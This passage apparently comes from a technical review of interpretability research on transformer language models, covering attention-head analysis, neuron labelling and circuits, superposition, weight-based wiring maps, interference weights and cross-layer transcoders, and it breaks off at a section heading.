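$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U$$

where $E$ holds the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary, $W_{VO}$ is the head's combined value and output matrix, and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ estimates how much the head raises the score of token $t$ when it attends to token $s$. If the row for "France" has "Paris" near the top, and the row for "Egypt" has "Cairo", the head probably maps countries to capitals.

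To measure this, Elhelo and Geva collected token pairs for 20 operations, which they call relations. These include mapping a country to its capital, a verb to its past tense and an English word to its French translation. The score of a head for relation $R$ is the fraction of pairs $(s,t)$ for which $t$ is among the $k$ highest entries in row $s$:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[t \in \text{top}_k(m_s)\big]$$

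Here $D_R$ is the list of pairs and $m_s$ is row $s$. For most relations $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. A head counts as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15 per cent. Reversing the sign of $M$ reveals heads that lower the score of $t$, including copy suppression heads, for which $s$ and $t$ are the same token.

Elhelo and Geva applied this to six models, from GPT-2 xl to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They checked the scores against the heads' outputs on real prompts, and then switched heads off. For each relation, they removed the highest-scoring heads, up to 150 of them in Pythia 12B, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

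| Relation | Full model | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
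| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

The method therefore identifies groups of heads that matter for a relation, sometimes very cleanly. But the experiment doesn't confirm each head's label, and the effects in Llama 3.1 were often smaller.

A list of 20 relations can't cover everything that heads do, so Elhelo and Geva also ran an open-ended survey of all 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. For each head, they found the 30 tokens whose vectors it amplifies most, listed the five tokens it maps each of them to most strongly, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. One head, for instance, maps "day" to "month", "month" to "year" and "year" to "decade". GPT-4o found a pattern in 62 per cent of the heads. The share was 60 to 96 per cent in the middle and upper layers but 20 to 60 per cent in the early and last ones. In a human check, 80 per cent of GPT-4o's judgements about whether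 a pattern existed were correct.

Some of the gaps come from the method. $M$ contains no information about where a head attends, so an induction head and a head that copies names in any context could both show up as copiers. Token pairs also cannot express an operation that depends on position or on a phrase of several words. Finally, a head may do something different in context. For the relation between a word and its last letter in Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the weight-based score and the head's real output was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself, and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt.

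### Heads that resist a label

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 with a tool Anthropic built for examining heads on a broad sample of text. One is an induction head that matches more loosely than those in GPT-2. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because it matches the vowel sound instead of the token.

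Earlier work had described the second head as measuring the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the fragments of long words. They plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which these vary most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters. This is about as clear as a polysemantic head gets, but the description was still incomplete. When they tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. This cutoff had not been apparent from the head's attention patterns or features.

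The third head was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text it seems to do something more general, finding content that the model has marked as relevant and copying it when it is about to come up. This general description fits both a dialogue between two speakers and a sentiment-classification task, but different features are active in each. Luger and colleagues guess that the head has a single function, but they can't verify this because they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

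The fourth head mostly attends between places and people. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98 per cent of cases, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the correct ones. The pattern was much harder to see on ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a". An earlier head had written Zambian features at that position, so "a" carried information that isn't visible in the text. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They believe they have found only part of what this head does with places.

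All four heads do something recognisable on their own, but in attention superposition, several heads would jointly carry out a computation that is hard to recognise in any one of them. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model, although some methods that split up a model's weights do produce parts that span several heads. If attention superposition is common, a list of labels for individual heads will leave out some computations even when every label is accurate.

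### Automated labels for neurons

One person can inspect the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, but even this small model has 36,864 neurons, so neuron surveys rely on automation. In a 2023 OpenAI project, researchers used GPT-4 to write a label for every neuron in GPT-2 xl. They scored each label by having a model use it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in a text, then comparing the predictions with the real activations. The labels often fitted poorly. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who started the project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, writes that it found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

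Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, also from 2023, found neurons similarly hard to interpret in a one-layer model with 512 neurons. A human rater scored neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Features from a sparse autoencoder scored far higher, and much of the field moved from studying neurons to studying learned features.

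A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple role, or that the person or model labelling it failed to find one. Labelling has since improved. In 2024, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, described all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They generated 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one from which a second model could best predict the neuron's activations. The chosen descriptions scored slightly better than those people wrote for a sample of the neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) can give a neuron more than one label by sorting its activations into clusters, such as one for causation and one for uses of a preposition, and describing each cluster separately.

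### Circuits made of neurons

Better labels would help little if a behaviour depended on too many neurons for anyone to follow. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits became about 100 times smaller when they used neurons' own activations instead of the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. A common argument for sparse autoencoders was that they need far fewer units than neurons do, but Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies made the wrong comparison because they compared autoencoder features with these output numbers.

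They closed the remaining gap by changing how they score each neuron's importance. Their method, RelP, works much like edge attribution patching, but it calculates the gradient on a simplified copy of the model that holds attention weights and other nonlinear factors fixed at their values for the current prompt. It needs one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients they tested needs ten.

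The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". A circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for nearly perfect scores on two measures. The model still chose the right verb form when every other neuron was set to its average, and it largely lost the ability when only the circuit's neurons were set to theirs. The attention heads ran normally throughout, so the circuit leaves out how the model moves information from the subject to the verb.

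Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Turning a group up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

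These experiments are good evidence that some neurons have the roles their labels suggest, but they don't show this for the 234 neurons outside the chosen groups. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Circuits for similar prompts may also share few neurons, which would make it hard to build a general account from them.

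### Goodfire's neuron surveys

Cammarata makes a much broader claim, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The claim concerns "neuron poles", which matter because neurons in most current models differ from those in GPT-2. Such a neuron takes two readings of the residual stream $x$ and multiplies them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

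The vectors $g$ and $u$ are learned weights, and SiLU is a curve similar to the one in GPT-2's neurons. The first reading works as a gate, and the second can make the activation $a$ strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds its output vector to the stream when $a$ is positive and the reverse of that vector when $a$ is negative. These two signs, or poles, can have different functions.

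In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and people do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Cammarata warns against reading much into the exact numbers, which depend on what counts as one job and on how far down the range of activations one looks. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Counting weak responses adds themes to a neuron, though Cammarata says these are usually related to the main one.

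The 2023 project scored how well a label predicted activations in an older model, while the audit counts how many jobs a pole appears to have, so the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not measure progress on one scale.

In November 2026, a second Goodfire team published a more detailed study of a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first measured how many neuron activations the model needs. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent to zero for each token, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent, though this average can hide larger damage to rare abilities. The 92.2 per cent covers only neurons in the experts that the router selects. In a reply to the Goodfire work, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that the model also has a shared expert, which processes every token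 and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If its neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18 per cent of the neurons in use, not 7.8 per cent.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons cause a neuron to fire strongly and which later ones use its output, then grouped the firings into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Earlier studies asked instead whether the texts that activate a neuron share a topic. Tigges and colleagues treat that question as secondary, so a neuron that fires on two topics can still count as having one function. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

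Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** Given a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. That is a fairly easy comparison, since a description such as "Colorado" will rule out nearly all random passages whether or not the neuron also fires on Utah.
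- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers put these predictions in place of the real values. This recovered 73 per cent of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that they could have restored. If switching it off raised the error by 0.010 and the best possible substitute would have undone 0.008 of that, the simulation would have undone about 0.0058. The figure applies only where the neuron is strongly active.
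- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text, and the neurons fired more strongly on it than on anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is the most convincing of the three results, because the description had to predict something beyond the data.

The results apply mainly to a neuron's extreme activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at these extremes. The other 94 per cent of activations are individually weak, and the descriptions give much less information about them.

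Since these figures came from a single model, inneratom-ai tested 23 others or related ones, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In every family of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still went up:

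| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-line description, an account to this standard of how the model predicts one token would be 286,000 lines long. The reply also reports that in two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't repeated this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where routing depends much less on which token it is.

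### Why a neuron would mix concepts

The dispute over these surveys is partly about what causes polysemantic neurons. If the cause is superposition, concepts are grouped into neurons almost arbitrarily, so knowing one concept in a neuron tells a researcher little about the others. Researchers would then have to separate the concepts before they could study the model.

Cammarata proposes a different cause, "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by responding to one thing and comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last might think the combination was arbitrary. Cammarata reports finding this pattern wherever neurons were tracked through training for the essay.

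The strongest evidence in the essay comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that had supplied some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Researchers who first studied it could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with more modern architectural features, keeping the size and data the same, and could then easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of them. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, the smaller networks also didn't show the worse superposition that would be expected. They had neurons for broader concepts instead, such as one for all cars where a larger network has several for particular kinds.

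This seriously challenges the older reading of InceptionV1 but is less decisive for language models, which have to store far more unrelated facts. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. It is hard to say what would count against it, because a chain of associations can link almost any two topics. Researchers can't distinguish growth from arbitrary packing by looking at a neuron's final set of topics unless they have watched the neuron during training or fixed the standard for "related" in advance. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90 per cent estimate.

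The best evidence for superposition concerns weak activations. The one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* had a feature for Hebrew text that was not visible in any single neuron. Luger and colleagues cite it as an example of what they would like to find in attention, a feature hidden in the weak activations of many units that each look interpretable when strongly active. An audit of strong activations would give such neurons clear labels and miss the Hebrew feature. Even if removing the weak activations in a large model barely changes its average error, they may still carry information that matters on a small share of texts.

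Luger and colleagues also explain why mixing behaviours is a bigger problem for neurons than for heads. A head can write the outputs of different behaviours in different directions, so later components can distinguish them. A neuron has only one output vector, so if it fires for two unrelated reasons, later components need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them, which is superposition by definition.

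In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output. Their results suggest that a neuron represents unrelated concepts less often than its inputs imply. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John the Evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

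Superposition may also occur in one part of a transformer and not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression much more, because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. She also notes that one method of splitting a model's weights found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If each neuron held several concepts, one would expect more parts than neurons.

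Architecture may also explain some of the disagreement. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons and mixture-of-experts layers both encourage models to use few neurons at a time. If so, both results could be correct, with badly mixed neurons in the one-layer model from 2023 and mostly clean ones in Qwen3-32B.

The choice of test data matters under either theory. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to both Goodfire publications, returns to the original reasons for interpreting models, which include explaining unexpected behaviour and anticipating it in new situations. For that purpose, a description has to hold on prompts unlike the ones that produced it. Practical tests have had mixed results so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen with the help of their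 descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Labeling neurons individually also doesn't explain how they work together. In their first study, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could understand what each one contributed, but no single neuron represented the fact itself.

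## Wiring maps computed from the weights alone

A wiring map uses a model's weights to measure, for every pair of parts, how well the later part can read what the earlier one writes. The weights stay the same whatever text the model processes, so the map doesn't depend on a choice of prompts. A circuit, by contrast, describes the model on the prompts chosen for the study, and a neuron's label may fail on text unlike the examples used to produce it. The weights are also finite, so a researcher can examine all of them, which is impossible with all possible inputs. The MAPS method also uses the weights, but to infer what single heads do.

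### Scoring a connection

Richard Zhe Wang's *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, from August 2026, maps whole models in this way. Wang gives each pair the coupling coefficient $C$ described earlier, which runs from 0 to 1. For two neurons, $C$ is the absolute cosine similarity between the vector the first writes and the second's input weights.

Suppose the residual stream had only four numbers. One neuron adds multiples of (3, 4, 0, 0) to it, and a later neuron has input weights (0, 2, 0, 0). Their dot product is 8 and their lengths are 5 and 2, so $C = 8/10 = 0.8$. A later neuron with input weights (0, 0, 1, 0) would give $C = 0$, because its weights are zero for both of the numbers that the first neuron changes. Doubling either neuron's weights leaves $C$ the same, so $C$ measures alignment, not overall strength.

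A head in GPT-2 small writes in up to 64 directions and reads in up to 64. For two heads, the score is a weighted average over all pairs of directions:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's squared weight on its output direction $\ell$, $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its input direction $k$, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between those two directions. The score is high only when the writer's strongest output directions align with the reader's strongest input directions.

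Directions chosen at random also overlap a little. Wang proves that the average $C^2$ under random rotation is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. This average is 0.25 in the four-number example and 1/768, or about 0.0013, in GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 small value corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036. The same baseline applies to heads and neurons.

Each pair of heads gets three scores, because a later head can use an earlier head's output in three ways. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) defines these three types of composition. In Q-composition, the output enters the later head's queries and affects what that head attends to. In K-composition, it enters the keys and changes which positions match a query. In V-composition, it enters the values and changes the information that the later head moves.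 Elhage and colleagues introduced the scores in 2021 and applied them to a few heads in small models. Wang extended the same formula to neurons, the embeddings at the start of the stream and the unembedding at the end.

### Seven models mapped

The result covers 18 classes of connection, such as head to neuron, in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. Wang found a way to compute the head scores from 64-by-64 matrices instead of 768-by-768 ones, without approximation, which makes the map cheap to build on a single consumer graphics card:

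| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Head to head (three scores per pair) | 28,512 | 1.5 million |
| Between heads and neurons | 10.2 million | 1.0 billion |
| Neuron to neuron | 623 million | 133 billion |
| To or from the embeddings and unembedding | 111,600 | 1.1 million |
| All possible connections | 633 million | 134 billion |
| Time to build the map | 15 seconds | 11 minutes |

Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs, depending on the model, overlap more than two standard deviations above or below what random directions would give. Before training, only about 5 per cent do. For K-composition in GPT-2 small, 55 per cent of pairs overlap significantly more than chance and 34 per cent significantly less. In two Pythia models, the unusually strong overlaps appeared within the first thousand training steps, and the unusually weak ones mostly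 came later.

Too many pairs are above chance for that threshold to separate out the important connections. Wang therefore compared each head pair with others of the same kind that were the same number of layers apart, and kept 1,051 of the 28,512 pairs as outliers.

The pattern is different for neurons, where most pairs are at chance level but 2,066 pairs in GPT-2 small have a $C$ of at least 0.5. Chance predicts no pairs that high. On ordinary text, the activations of these linked neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This suggests that many of the strong links matter in practice, although two neurons can also correlate because they respond to the same input.

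### Switching off one community of heads

To check the map against known results, Wang used a standard algorithm to divide GPT-2 small's heads into communities with many internal links. One of the five communities it found had 30 heads, including all five of the heads that behave most like induction heads. For each of those five heads, the map also ranked head 4.11, a known previous-token head, as the strongest source of K-composition. Both results came from the weights, with no information about what the heads do.

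Wang then tested whether the community is responsible for copying. Each test prompt had 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. GPT-2 small's average error was 12.6 nats on the first block and 0.2 on the repeat. (Nats are the usual unit of prediction error, and guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give an error of 10.8.) When Wang fixed the outputs of all 30 heads in the community at their averages, the error on the repeat rose to 11.8, which removed 94.7 per cent of the benefit from copying. Fixing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9 per cent. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 per cent, so the community also includes other heads that contribute to copying.

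The evidence from five other models is weaker. GPT-2 medium gave a similar result, but in Pythia-2.8B the community included 443 of the 1,024 heads, which locates copying only roughly. In GPT-2 large, removing the community also raised the error on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which suggests general damage. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets of heads matched by layer eliminated 97.1 per cent of the benefit, so the test shows nothing about that model's community.

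Another experiment has the same problem. Wang combined the scores of all heads to find two directions in the residual stream that seemed important for copying. Deleting them removed 82 to 96 per cent of the benefit in six models. In the three Pythia models, however, deleting them also raised the error on ordinary text by 8 to 10 nats, which leaves a model little better than guessing. The evidence that these directions serve copying in particular is stronger in GPT-2 small, where the error rose by 1.6 nats.

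Links from neurons had a smaller effect. Holding fixed the 1,000 neurons most strongly connected to GPT-2 small's induction heads removed 19.5 per cent of the copying benefit, compared with 0.1 per cent for random neurons. Holding only the top 100 fixed removed less than 1 per cent.

### Another measure of overlap

The choice of formula affects which connections appear on the map. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the composition score gives too much influence to a few directions with large weights. Their alternative, the projection kernel, counts every direction equally:

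$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles between the 64-dimensional space that one head writes to and the 64-dimensional space that another reads from. The result is 64 if the two spaces are identical and 10 if they share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular. It averages 5.3 for random spaces in GPT-2 small.

Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures mostly agree, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. A wiring diagram would show these top pairs, so two reasonable formulas can produce quite different diagrams of the same model.

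Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the measures by checking how well each picked out 36 heads with known roles, most of them from the indirect-object study. On a scale from 0 to 1, the projection kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The 36 heads are a quarter of the model's total, so choosing at random would score about 0.25. The projection kernel also did better in two other small models. But this test favours whichever measure best reproduces findings from one task, and Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may capture other relationships. Their diagram of the 30 strongest links of each kind also missed some connections that the indirect-object study reported.

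Their diagram did lead to a discovery about head 4.7, a hub that reads from directions many earlier heads write to and writes to directions many later heads read from. This suggested that the head might just pass on information at each position. The head mostly attends to the current token, which supported the guess. It is still unclear what the head adds, because the residual stream already carries information forward.

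### Connections that compression creates

These maps connect heads and neurons. If a head does several jobs, a strong link to it doesn't reveal which job the link serves. Wang suggests mapping features instead, and researchers at Anthropic have already computed such connections. They used virtual weights, which for a pair of features reduce to a single number:

$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

where $d_s$ is the direction that feature $s$ writes and $e_t$ is the direction that feature $t$ reads.

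The main obstacle is that many of these numbers are by-products of superposition. Take the three arrows set 120 degrees apart in a plane, and suppose that three features write in those directions and three later features read from them. Each later feature should respond to just one of the earlier ones. The virtual weights are:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writer 1** | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
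| **Writer 2** | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Writer 3** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Only the three 1s help the model's predictions. The other six entries are interference weights, connections that exist because the features share too little space, and they are useless or harmful to those predictions. Real models compress far more than this. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers and the later layers each contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream.

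In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the problem in very small networks. They trained a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. One could remove each weight in turn and see whether predictions improve, but with 10 million features there would be 100 trillion ordered pairs, each with a weight to test. The researchers call their results very preliminary, but suggest that interference may be "the fundamental bottleneck" for analysing a model's circuits as a whole.

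A larger language model shows the same symptoms. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, computed virtual weights between features of an 18-layer model, using a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for its MLP layers. One feature promotes the names of games, but many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. They therefore adjusted each weight by how strongly the two features are active together:

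$$V^{\text{adj}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over text. Many more of the top connections then made sense. But some extremely small virtual weights moved to the top of the list, so the new ranking owes much to the activation statistics. Those statistics come from a sample of text, so the adjusted map no longer holds for every input. Ameisen and colleagues also found that most connections were interpretable if they kept only features active on two-digit addition problems, which amounts to choosing a task again.

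### Every connection in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic studied interference in a language model small enough to measure in detail. They trained a transformer with one layer, four heads and 2.9 million parameters, then replaced its MLP layer with 4,096 features, adding back whatever the features failed to reproduce. They then wrote out all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores.

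For example, the model has to predict the final "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output is for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Other contributions outweigh it, and the model still gives "E" a reasonable probability.

Turner and colleagues scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight $w$ that acts directly on an output token, it is

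$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p$ is the probability that the model gives the output token. Suppose one weight of 2 favours a token with a probability of one in a million, and another of 0.5 favours a token with a probability of 30 per cent. Where the source is active at strength 1, the first contributes 0.000002 and the second 0.026. The smaller weight is about 13,000 times as effective.

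Helpfulness is the average rise in prediction error when a weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. The researchers used 537 million tokens of text to estimate the effectiveness of every weight. Measuring helpfulness takes much more computation, so they did it only for some weights, including a random sample of 7,765.

A weight's size did not reliably indicate whether it was helpful or harmful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful, but elsewhere helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Ranking weights by effectiveness worked better, moving "utions" far down the list for "IN" and putting "T" and "E" at the top. The most effective weights in the model were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective ones included both kinds, so Turner and colleagues could not use the score to remove all the harmful weights.

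They could remove many weights at little cost, starting with the least effective:

| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Rise in error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Even the smallest of these versions has 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1 per cent of the weights makes the two numbers similar, but performance was much worse. A better way of choosing weights may not help enough, because 47.6 per cent of the randomly sampled weights were helpful on average. Keeping 90 per cent of the total benefit might require only 2.4 per cent of the weights, or about 8 million. But that estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more damage.

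Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units. Using groups such as languages or parts of speech might require far fewer connections, but the researchers have not found a set of units that works. Their measurements take too much computation for large models.

Even a weight that isn't interference can mislead when read alone. The largest positive weights into one feature came from token positions, although the feature fires at line breaks in code. A second path, through attention, carried almost the opposite position signal, so their sum was nearly constant. The researchers found what controls the feature only by looking at both paths while the model processed text.

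### Channels and what they carry

Wang describes the communication map as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic". Whether information passes between two parts depends on what the earlier part writes for a given text and, if the later part is a head, on where that head attends. Layer normalisation also rescales what each part reads by an amount that varies with the text. In Kimi K3 the strength of the links between layers varies with the text too, so its weights alone would not determine how strong a connection is.

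The weights give even less information about content. Wang tested the induction community because its function was already known, and the map does not describe the other four communities. Yamagiwa and colleagues tried to infer content by finding the vocabulary tokens closest to the directions in which each head writes. For head 10.6, many of these tokens were words about politics. But when they measured which tokens the heads favoured on ordinary web text, they found no meaningful pattern.

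## Substitute models that can be traced feature by feature

A wiring map doesn't show what information its connections carry, and no single label fits a head or MLP layer that does several jobs. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore worked with features. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using features, substituted it for those layers, and traced how the features influence one another on a chosen prompt.

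### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders also produce features, but they make it hard to follow a computation through an MLP layer because their features tend to be combinations of many neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out that a researcher may have to examine more neurons than is feasible to explain how a feature before the layer affects a feature after it.

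A transcoder instead imitates the MLP layer's computation by predicting the layer's output from its input. It is a wide MLP with one hidden layer, and its hidden units are the features. As with an autoencoder, training favours accurate outputs that use only a few active features.

Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and of every later one. The activations of the features at layer $\ell$ are

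$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream and each row of $W_{enc}^\ell$ is the direction that one feature reads. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

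$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature therefore has a separate output vector for each MLP layer it can write to. Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the squared error of the predictions, and the second discourages the use of many features:

$$L_{\text{error}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

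Here $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output, $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ contains all of feature $i$'s output vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1. If the expression in brackets is 3, its tanh is 0.995, so doubling the feature's activation adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers, give shorter explanations. In many models the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying information to preserve its influence. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, every round of amplification appears as another step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced it to features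 in layer 1.

Researchers trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active for each token in the research model and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A substitute model replaces the output of every MLP layer with the transcoder's predictions, while the attention layers run as usual. The best substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, since it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Still, a substitute that predicts a different token half the time can't replace the original in general. Small errors in early layers change the input to later layers, and the errors build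 up.

### Making the substitute match on one prompt

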